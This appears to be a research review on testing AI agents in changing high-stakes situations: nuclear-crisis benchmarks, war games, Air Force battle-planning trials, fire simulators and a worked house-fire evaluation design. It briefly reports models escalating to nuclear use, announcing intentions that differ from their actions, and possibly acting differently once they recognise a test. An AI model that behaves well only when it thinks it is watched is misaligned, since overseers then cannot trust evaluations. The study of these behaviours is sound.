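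The benchmark measures what a model tends to recommend. It has no answer key because experts often disagree about the right foreign policy. In one example from CSIS's online summary of the results, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force in about 17% of two-option escalation questions, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 45%. A government choosing between the two models would want to know this, even if nobody can say which figure is better. Jensen and colleagues prefer this format partly because they consider crisis simulations too cumbersome to rerun every time a developer changes a model.

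Asking a model the same question several times can show how stable its preferences are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) put each of 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. It gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

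The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 10% of answers when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences that called the crisis a threat to national survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had less effect than changing the country, raising the rate by at most eight percentage points.

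The list of options is also a limitation. In a small follow-up, models could answer "none of the above" and propose something else. They did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Such a plan depends on how the other side responds, which a single answer can't test.

### Playing out the crisis

In a war game, the other side responds to the model's decisions. Early results were worrying. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed when the scenario did. Other researchers found that AI does not necessarily cause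 escalation in war games.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models over many more turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

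| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out three games in which a model played against itself.)

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents learned they could push it. With a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use in every game. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a threat as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A written question describing an opponent with a record of restraint could not show how a model's own earlier choices lead an opponent to misjudge it.

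Payne attributes the change in GPT-5.2 mainly to the deadlines. All six of its wins in 12 games against other models came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, this would have happened only about 3% of the time, so something about those games probably mattered. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, including a feared first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, and GPT-5.2 played Gemini in five of them but in only one of the other four games. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios.

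Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. This pattern could appear only in a test where a model can fall behind and has to decide how to respond. No people played the same game, so it is unclear whether the refusal to concede comes from the models or from a contest that rewards winning. Human players who know that nobody will die might not surrender either.

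Some outcomes were also more severe than the models intended. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lesser action, which the accident rule then escalated. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once.

Payne relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which includes remarks about exploiting a reputation for unpredictability. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a 2026 study of similar games, cautions against treating such private reasoning logs as a transparent view of how a model thinks. It recommends using these experiments to generate hypotheses, not to replace research with people.

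### One model in both kinds of test

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the nuclear benchmark. It recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 0.01% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, but it reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games.

A game offers many chances to cross the line, so some difference is to be expected. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model has the same independent chance p of using nuclear weapons on every turn, then

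chance of using them at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^16

With p at 0.01%, that is about 0.16%. Reaching 64% would require a p of about 6%, at least 600 times the rate in the written test, so repetition alone cannot explain the gap.

Other differences between the benchmark and the games might explain why GPT-5.2 behaved differently in them. In the benchmark, it advised real countries, had one option for nuclear use and had nothing to win. In the games, it led an invented country, had several levels of nuclear use to choose from and could lose, and accidents sometimes made its actions more extreme. The comparison therefore doesn't show that playing over several turns caused the difference, but it is a good reason not to infer from a model's written recommendations how it will behave in a long contest. Researchers could test the effect of playing over several turns by stopping a game at various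 points and giving the same model the same position as a written question.

### Agreement with human players

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises, three about international disputes and one about a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or an organisation, such as the US emergency agency FEMA, and picked economic, security and political actions from menus of three to six options. The international exercises had a second round.

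In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude agreeing most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Choosing at random from this many options would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so the models did little better than chance in that round.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but the difference may have a simpler explanation. The students learned and discussed the first-round results before making their second choices, whereas under the published prompt the models had to provide both rounds in a single reply. The models therefore apparently had no first-round results to respond to, which made the test static for them even though it had two rounds. Like the students, they chose harsher actions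 in the second round, but for the same reason this cannot have been a reaction to events.

The first-round result is more useful, and agreement was highest in the wildfire exercise. But the comparison group consisted of students, and a model's agreement with one group means little without a measure of how often two groups of people agree.

### Battle planning in the US Air Force

The US Air Force has tested software with its own personnel in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes a two-week event where service members, companies and Air Force programmers built prototype tools to speed up decisions in fast-moving battles.

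The official results of the second experiment, that summer, were favourable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools were about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. In a third experiment, in September, producing complete, workable courses of action took tens of seconds instead of minutes or tens of minutes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management a collaborative effort across borders*.

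A plan that is as good as a person's but arrives several minutes earlier may work in a battle where the person's plan would come too late. In the Gaia2 and ROAR experiments, by contrast, slow models had problems with running clocks. An officer quoted by the U.S. Department of War said the tests took place under conditions that "resemble real-world battle management".

The speed of planning is more impressive than the number of plans. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is over 300 per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 50 minutes to read them. Fire commanders usually think of one workable action and check it, so hundreds of alternatives help only if there is a reliable way to sort them.

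The share of valid plans matters more. In one case, the Air Force estimated that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Removing at least two-thirds of the failures with one change is encouraging, but it also implies that many of them had a common cause. If each plan had an independent 30% chance of being invalid, three plans would all be invalid less than 3% of the time. When plans fail for the same reason, all the plans for a problem can be invalid together, so extra options offer much less protection.

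These figures describe only the software's plans. The Air Force wants people and software to perform better together, which depends on whether officers notice the invalid plans. Officers may miss them, since an algorithm's predictions misled the nursing students and nurses.

### Teams of agents at a simulated wildfire

In Brehmer's simulated forest fires, one person commanded eight units. CREW-Wildfire, a simulator first described in 2025, gives the job to teams of language-model agents. The fire spreads from one small area of the map to the next, depending on slope, vegetation, moisture and wind. The agents control four types of worker with different abilities, and their tasks include scouting, cutting down trees, moving people and equipment, rescuing civilians and putting out the fire.

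*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) extended the simulator to 25 missions to study how such teams should organise themselves. The missions range in size from three agents with the same role to 50 workers, and some change unexpectedly while the team carries out its plan.

Team size affects the task's difficulty. With n workers, there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to coordinate, or three pairs for three workers and 1,225 for 50. If one of the 50 commands the rest, only 49 links remain, but every report must pass through a single agent that may fall behind. A written question about firefighting tests neither problem. The simulator can also recreate the same landscape, so researchers could compare two ways of organising a team, or a team of agents with a team of people.

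Evidence about AI in firefighting is otherwise scattered. *AI4Fire*, a 2026 review and evaluation, found no earlier work that both surveyed language models across fire-related tasks and tested one set of current models under the same rules. Research on building fires mostly concerned safety codes and investigations, while research on wildfires concerned images and forecasts. In the one direct comparison of forecasts that *AI4Fire* lists, a specialised model beat an agent based on GPT-4, now several generations old. Forecasting how intensely a fire will burn is useful to a commander, but deciding where to send crews is a different skill.

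### A strategy simulation in which exam scores stopped predicting success

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compared models' static benchmark scores with their results in a simulation that responds to their decisions. The setting is business, but it shares several difficulties with military command: decisions have effects for years, money spent cannot be recovered, and results arrive late and are hard to interpret.

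Thirty-four models each ran a fictional battery company for up to eight simulated years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but its sales fall around year four. A newer type could replace it, but developing it takes several years of research and may fail. Every year the model sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. The simulation fires a model if its forecasts are too far off or it loses money three years in a row.

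Many models were probably trained on text about this simulation, because business schools use it widely. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore changed all the names and rewrote the introduction. None of the six could give useful advice about the simulation under its new name.

The overall score combines total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery. Each is rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1:

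rescaled result = (result − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

The score is the average of the three. Models released up to early 2025 generally improved on earlier ones. Several beat the average of 249 MBA students, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored highest. Scores then fell, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all below the student average.

The same break appears in the comparison with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. Higher GPQA scores went with better simulation results among the earlier models but worse results among the newest, so a buyer who used GPQA to choose among the newest models would have tended to pick a worse manager. Ratings of how well the models chat showed a similar pattern.

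The newest models did poorly because they concentrated on the established battery. GPT-5, for example, paused research on the new battery because of its long lead times and poor fit with the current market. These models made good profits but had little to replace the old business. They also tended to get fired earlier, although the main pattern persisted in an easier version where models could not be fired.

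Whether this was bad strategy depends partly on the goal, which the instructions did not state. Suppose model A has rescaled results of 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new battery, and model B has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, B wins by 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A wins by 0.62 to 0.58. Allen and McDonald chose equal weights and acknowledge that the score is sensitive to this choice. The students also had an advantage because their course covered the conflict between an old technology and a new one.

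Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5 and the other leading models did slightly better. The earlier winners did much worse, because they neglected the old business too soon and were fired. Average scores fell, but newer models now tended to beat older ones. GPQA scores also rise with newer models, so they would probably have predicted these results reasonably well. The reversal therefore holds for one set of instructions, but it does not show that models have become worse at strategy as their exam scores have risen.

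The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulation pauses for each decision. No one appears to have published a similar comparison for war games or simulated fires, in which the same models take static tests and then command under the same conditions. The contrasting results for GPT-5.2 come from two separate studies, which is too little evidence to show whether a static score predicts how well a model would command.

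## Criteria for evaluating AI agents that will act in changing situations

Researchers need to decide what counts as good performance in a simulated emergency before they can compare models' results there with their exam scores.

### Whether an AI has to decide as experts do

A test should score an AI agent on outcomes, such as whether a fire crew gets out in time, rather than on whether it decides the way a fire commander does. Commanders don't have time to compare many options, but a fast model might, and it could also read every sensor in a building once a second.

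*Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025) borrows a distinction from research on human judgment between coherence, which means that judgments fit together logically, and correspondence, which means that they match the world. A rule of thumb can violate logic and still predict well. For an agent that gives orders at a fire, correspondence matters more. Coherence still matters when people work with the agent, because an officer can't check an order that doesn't follow from the reasons given for it. But testers can measure this benefit directly, by seeing whether officers can predict the agent's next order and catch its mistakes.

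Field research is still useful because it shows what anyone in charge at a fire or on a hospital ward has to do. They must find cues that nobody has pointed out, give up a first explanation when it stops fitting, and act before it is too late. A test of AI agents should require these things, though an AI may do them in its own way.

### What the situation should contain

The situation should keep changing while the agent thinks. If it pauses, an agent can earn full marks even when it takes so long to decide that a real fire would have grown out of control. Running each scenario with the clock on and again with it paused shows how much thinking time hurts the agent's performance. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a running clock in a simulator where AI models direct robots that fight house fires and lead people to safety. The fire can spread to more furniture while a model is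 choosing where to send a robot.

The agent should also have to look for cues, some of which are misleading. Testers can record which cues it asked for and when, and they should measure whether it found the important ones in time. More searching doesn't always lead to better results. In one FireGround task, GPT-6.1 Terra explored 72% of the home and saved 19% of the property value at stake, while Claude Haiku 5.5 explored 37% and saved 24%.

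In some scenarios, testers should plant a change that makes the agent's first interpretation of the situation wrong. They can then measure how long the agent takes to notice the problem, from when a decisive cue becomes available to when the agent first tries to check its interpretation. They can also measure how long it takes to revise its plan, from when it gets the evidence to when it gives the order that replaces the old plan. Other scenarios should begin with the same signs but contain no such change, so that an agent that always abandons its plan loses marks.

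Some actions in the test should have delayed or irreversible effects, because an agent that can undo everything can succeed by trial and error. Testers should count irreversible mistakes separately from those the agent repaired. They should also check whether the agent repeats an order because the first one hasn't taken effect yet, as players did in the beer game.

An evaluation should include goals that conflict and score each one separately. In the FireGround task that combines firefighting with rescue, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra saved almost the same share of property (41% and 40%) and protected people's health about equally well (48% and 51%). But GPT-6 Luna got 53% of the people to safety, while GPT-6.1 Terra got 86%. The size of this gap is uncertain because each model had only 18 runs in six homes, but a score based on property and health alone would not have shown it.

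### How to score the agent

An agent should earn credit for recognising its limits and asking for help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how well an agent recognises its limits. Calibration is whether an agent that says it is 80% sure succeeds 80% of the time. Discrimination is how often an agent is more confident about a task it completes than about one it fails. An agent that says "80%" every time and succeeds at 80% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its stated confidence which tasks it will fail.

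In an emergency, the agent also has to ask for help while it can still make a difference. The evaluation should give no credit for a late call and deduct a little for a needless one. When to call depends on how much worse a preventable loss is than a needless call. For example, if losing a crew is 200 times as bad as calling a senior officer needlessly, the agent should call whenever it estimates more than a 0.5% chance of a loss that the officer could prevent.

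Testers should also run each scenario several times and report the bad outcomes beside the average. Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency from p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose one agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task. Its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. Another agent always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, which gives a consistency of 1. Both succeed 80% of the time on average, but staff can learn which two tasks not to give the second agent.

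Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average. They score safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of violations. This score can also hide severe failures. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so an agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks and an agent with severe ones in 2.5% both score 0.975. Severe violations should therefore also be counted separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the measures separate, including how long an agent takes to return to safety, and setting a minimum standard for each before testing begins.

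### What to compare the agent with

To interpret an agent's score, testers need experts' scores under the same conditions. When Zu and colleagues limited the models to camera images, teams of human players saved 42% of the property in the combined task and the best model saved 32%. But GPT-6.1 Terra got 67% of the people out, while the human teams got 58% out. Only three human teams played this task, so the comparison is rough. Experts also need time to practise with the controls, since unfamiliar software may have held back the physicians who competed with MIRA.

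If the agent will advise people, testers should measure how well the person and the agent perform together, including in cases where the AI is wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) emphasises testing teams in abnormal situations that may be beyond the AI's limits. How people and software share the work also matters. In simulated searches for improvised explosive devices, Singh (2025) changed how the person took part but kept the technical performance the same, and the results changed significantly.

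Finally, evaluators have to check the scores against real outcomes. A fire service could let an agent follow live radio traffic and record the orders it would give, without showing them to anyone. Comparing those orders with what happened would show whether the agent predicted a collapse. The comparison would not show what would have happened if crews had followed the orders, so it works better for testing warnings than plans.

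### The predictive-validity score

An agent that leads on a benchmark's published tasks may not lead on new ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 149-team competition between agents for industrial maintenance. For planning, the public and hidden rankings had a rank correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, though with so few teams the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

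In June 2026 they proposed ranking agents by a score that penalises variation:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank − γ × variation between tasks

The average comes from the original tasks. Variation in rank is how much the agent's rank changes across three checks. The first uses tasks held back from the same benchmark, the second uses a type of equipment not used in the original ranking, and the third rewords the tasks or adds irrelevant details. Variation between tasks is the interquartile range, the gap between the agent's 25th and 75th percentile results.

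The overall score is α times the average, minus β times the rank variation and γ times the task variation. The weights add up to 1, and changing them can change which agent scores higher. Suppose the average and both variations run from 0 to 1. Agent A has an average of 0.80, a rank variation of 0.40 and a task variation of 0.50, while agent B has 0.74, 0.10 and 0.30. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B scores 0.28 and A scores 0.18. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.65. Patel and colleagues plan to fit the weights to data but have not done so yet.

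The formula has two weaknesses. Testers must run the harder checks to calculate the variation in rank, so the score already contains some of the results it is meant to predict. A fair trial would need a separate set of tasks not used in the score. The interquartile range can also change sharply with a small change in performance when tasks are scored pass or fail. An agent that passes 74% of them has a range of 1, the largest possible, while one that passes 76% has a range of 0.

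Patel and colleagues state in advance what would refute their proposal, which is a strength. If rankings on the original tasks had a correlation of 0.85 or more with rankings on at least two of the three checks, they would accept that ordinary rankings carry over well enough. Another of their conditions, that the new top ten must overlap with the old one by less than 0.85, is easier to meet than it looks. Overlap is the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across the two lists, so replacing a single name meets the condition by lowering the overlap to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82.

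Patel and colleagues have published the plan for a pilot but have not tested the score at scale. If the pilot finds correlations above 0.95, they will scale back their claim. All their checks use one family of maintenance tasks, and they have no data linking rankings to real outcomes, such as how often operators overrule an agent. The score is therefore about whether a ranking holds on new test questions, a narrower question than whether the ranking predicts performance at work.

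### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the experiment with nursing students and nurses, developed a procedure for testing people and AI together. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose realistic cases of varying difficulty. Include some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it is badly wrong.
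2. Have people from the profession judge cases both with and without the AI's support.
3. Score the people's decisions, not the AI's.
4. Compare the results separately for good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

Ohio State University's promotional page for the method, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, also describes graphing the team's performance against the difficulty of the cases. A gentle decline means people are coping as the work gets harder, while a sudden drop shows where the team breaks down. The university says the graphs allow predictions beyond the conditions tested, but those predictions would be wrong if performance dropped suddenly just past the hardest case tested.

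The procedure has had more use than the predictive-validity score. The three researchers have applied it since 2020 in several safety-critical fields, and they say every test exposed significant weaknesses. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers admit that the procedure is slow and expensive and takes expertise to plan. They recommend helping people recognise and recover from AI mistakes as they work, rather than simply fixing each fault that a test reveals, because testers will always miss some.

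The nurse experiment used records of past patients. In a simulator, the same procedure could also show whether people recover after following bad advice.

### A simulated house fire

The following design applies the criteria to one kind of emergency. All of its numbers are invented.

An agent commands two fire crews at a two-storey house by text radio. The kitchen at the back is burning, and a neighbour says someone is asleep upstairs. One crew can keep the fire away from the stairs while the other brings the sleeper down, which takes until about 6:30 on the clock. A second fire, which nobody has reported, is burning in the basement and weakening the floor under the firefighters, like the fire that nearly killed the officer and his crew in Klein's study.

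| Time | What happens | What the agent hears | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Kitchen and basement are burning | Smoke at the back, someone upstairs | A walk round the house (90 seconds) reveals soot at a basement window |
| 2:00 | First crew starts spraying | Water is on the fire | The neighbour knows that there is a basement |
| 4:00 | Heat reaches the floor | The attic smoke alarm is sounding (misleading) | A thermal camera (20 seconds) shows that the floor is unusually hot |
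| 5:30 | Kitchen fire hardly shrinks | It is getting hotter and the water is doing little | The crew notices that the fire is strangely quiet |
| 7:30 | Floor starts to sag | The floor feels soft | |
| 9:00 | Floor collapses | | |

These times assume that the agent sends the crews in immediately. A crew needs a minute to leave, so 8:00 is the last safe time to order it out. Pulling everyone out at 4:00 would leave the sleeper inside. Breaking the basement window before a hose is ready feeds the fire and makes the collapse happen two minutes sooner, although nothing looks different at first. A crew that sprays through that window by 5:00 can save the floor. The agent can also call a senior officer, who takes a minute to reply.

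Every house also has a version with no basement fire. The agent hears the same reports up to 5:30, but in this version the water does little because the hose has a kink. The thermal camera shows a cool floor, so the agent should have the hose straightened and keep fighting the fire. If it orders everyone out, the house burns down.

The testers use this scoring sheet and fix the minimums before the first run. They do not add the items into a total.

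| Item | Measure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Share of hidden-fire runs in which everyone leaves before the collapse | The commanders' rate |
| Sleeper | Share of all runs in which the sleeper gets out alive | The commanders' rate |
| House | Share of harmless runs in which the house survives | Within 10 points of the commanders' rate |
| Noticing | Time from 4:00 to the first check of the floor or basement | None, but report the slowest tenth as well as the median |
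| Revising | Time from finding the heat below to giving new orders | None, but report the slowest tenth as well as the median |
| Irreversible mistakes | Number of times the agent opens the basement window too early | None, but describe every case |
| Asking for help | Calls in time to matter, late calls and needless calls | None |

There are 40 houses, each in two versions, and every model plays each version five times, for 400 runs per model. The timing of the collapse varies by house, so an agent can't succeed by learning the schedule.

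It is better to use many houses than to repeat a few of them many times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two sources of chance: which tasks happen to be in the test, and what the agent happens to do on each attempt. With T houses and K runs of each,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(b ÷ T + w ÷ (T × K))

where b is the variance between houses and w is the variance between runs of the same house. Suppose a model saves the crew 67% of the time, with b = 0.09 and w = 0.13. With 40 houses and five runs each, the margin is about 11 points either way. With ten houses and 20 runs each, it is about 19 points, although the total is still 200 runs.

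Estimating the rate of rare disasters takes far more runs. If an agent loses no crew in n independent runs, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 1.5% for 200 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a loss.

Twelve experienced fire commanders each play 20 scenarios after an hour's practice, and no commander sees the same house twice. Their 240 runs cover each of the 80 scenarios three times. They receive the same messages as the models, can give the same orders and work under the same time limits. The testers also try a simple rule, which is to follow the obvious plan and order everyone out at 7:00. The written exam uses the same houses, but each question lists all the cues and asks what to do next.

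| | Model X | Model Y | Commanders | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | 88% | 88% | 86% | – |
| Hidden fire: crew out in time | 91% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Houses where this happened in all five runs | 70% | 38% | – | 85% |
| Harmless version: house saved | 81% | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| Median time to first check | 45 s | 140 s | 50 s | – |
| Hidden fire, clock paused: crew out in time | 92% | 70% | – | – |
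| Hidden fire, all cues reported unasked: crew out in time | 93% | 89% | – | – |

Models X and Y have the same exam score, but Y loses a crew in 66 of 200 hidden-fire runs, compared with 18 for X. Pausing the clock hardly helps Y, so slow thinking isn't the main cause. Giving Y the cues without waiting for it to ask raises its success rate from 67% to 89%. This suggests that Y can interpret the evidence but often doesn't look for it. The exam missed this weakness because every question supplied the evidence.

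Y fails the crew minimum and X passes all the minimums shown. But Y saves more houses in the harmless version, so a fire service whose sensors automatically report floor temperatures might reasonably retest both models with them before choosing. The simple rule saves more crews than Y but loses every house that has no basement fire, so it would have looked like a good commander in a test without the harmless version.

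If X will advise a commander, a second group of 12 commanders would play with its advice on their screens. Their scenarios should include many in which X made mistakes when it played alone. Testers would report the results from those scenarios separately, then estimate the average effect by weighting all the results by how often X is right and wrong.

### Cost, noise and repeatability

Realistic tests cost more than written ones. Running 400 tests of 12 minutes each takes 80 hours of simulated time, or four hours if 20 run at once. If a run costs $2 in model use, the total is $800 per model, not much more than Song and colleagues' estimate for a full bug-fixing benchmark. The commanders and the simulator cost far more, but evaluators can reuse both for every later model. Bousetouane makes the same argument for having experts write traps and scoring rules once and reusing them. That study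 ran 47 combinations of agent and evaluator ten times each, with 50 turns per run, for a total of 23,500 turns.

Results from changing situations are also noisy. In one FireGround home, GPT-6 Luna saved an average of 25% of the property, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across three runs. Such variation is a reason to run more tests, but it may also be a finding about the agent, since a fire service would care how much its results vary. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs every task five times and discards runs that failed because of the test equipment, such as a crashed server. In an emergency test, however, a slow or broken connection may be part of the product, so testers should discard a run only if the fault that caused it to fail could not occur in service.

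AI judges add noise of their own. In a study cited by Patel and colleagues, an AI judge's agreement scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts. The simulator can avoid this noise for most of the scoring sheet because it records when the crew left and when the floor fell.

A running clock makes tests harder to repeat, since the same model may answer more slowly when its servers are busy. Testers can pause the simulator for each decision and then move its clock forward by a fixed amount for every word the model produced. They can also control when messages arrive, as Zeng and colleagues did, with a maximum wait so that a run can't stall. It makes sense to compare models under controlled timing, then check that the ranking holds in a smaller set of runs with natural timing.

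### Unrealistic simulators and models that recognise a test

A simulator may reward behaviour that would fail at a real fire. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tests agents on planted changes in computer systems, rates each change from 1 to 5 for how plausible it is in practice and, separately, for how faithfully the test reproduces it. The paper uses an AI model to assign these ratings, but experienced fire officers could rate fire scenarios. If Model X beats Model Y only in scenarios that officers rate as contrived, its lead is weak evidence that it would do better at real fires.

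The environment can also produce behaviour that testers credit to the agent, as *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns about simulated markets. If the simulated crew mentions the hot floor only in reply to one wording, the test measures whether the agent happens to use that wording. Zeng and colleagues checked their tasks for scoring errors by running different correct solutions, which had to pass, and deliberately faulty ones, which had to fail. Testers of the house-fire scenario could write similar scripts, such as one that finds the basement fire from the soot and another that finds it with the thermal camera.

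Realism can make a test harder without making it more valid. Smoke that blurs the text on a screen, for example, would lower everyone's score regardless of how well they command. A good check is to compare trainee firefighters with experienced commanders on the same scenarios. If the commanders do no better, the test probably measures something other than skill at a fire. Testers can also remove realistic features one at a time and leave out any that lower scores without improving the forecast of real results.

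A model may recognise that it is being tested, because a simulated fire probably looks simulated. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. Recognising a simulation doesn't help a model find a basement fire it would otherwise miss, but it might make the model follow safety rules it would ignore elsewhere. A model that has learned to expect a trap may also check every basement. The harmless versions limit the benefit of doing so, because a model that acts on every suspicion loses houses. Keeping the layouts private reduces the risk that models have seen them in training. The silent trial on live radio traffic is the best safeguard because its incidents are real. Testers can compare how often the model checks for hidden dangers in the trial and in the simulator.

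### When a static test is enough

A static test is enough to check knowledge, such as whether a model knows which fires need foam. It is also good for rejecting weak models early, since a model that can't choose the right order when given all the cues is unlikely to do better when it has to find them.

For other tasks, static questions are enough if they have already predicted similar models' results on the same kind of task, and testers keep checking that they still do. Song and colleagues found that their 100 short questions cost about a hundredth as much as a random sample of the real agent tasks that gave equally good forecasts. Where such a forecast works, running the full tasks on every new version of a model wastes money. Static questions are also easier to justify when the situation changes slowly compared with the time the model needs, or when a mistake does little harm and is easy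 to undo.

Whether to test models in a simulated emergency depends on how much a better choice is worth. Suppose a buyer using static scores picks the better of two leading models 60% of the time, and adding the simulation would raise that to 80%. If the better model is worth $50,000 more to the buyer, the simulation is worth up to 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000. The simulation would pay for itself many times over for an agent that sends people into burning buildings, but it may never do so for an assistant that sorts email, because the difference between the models may be worth so little.
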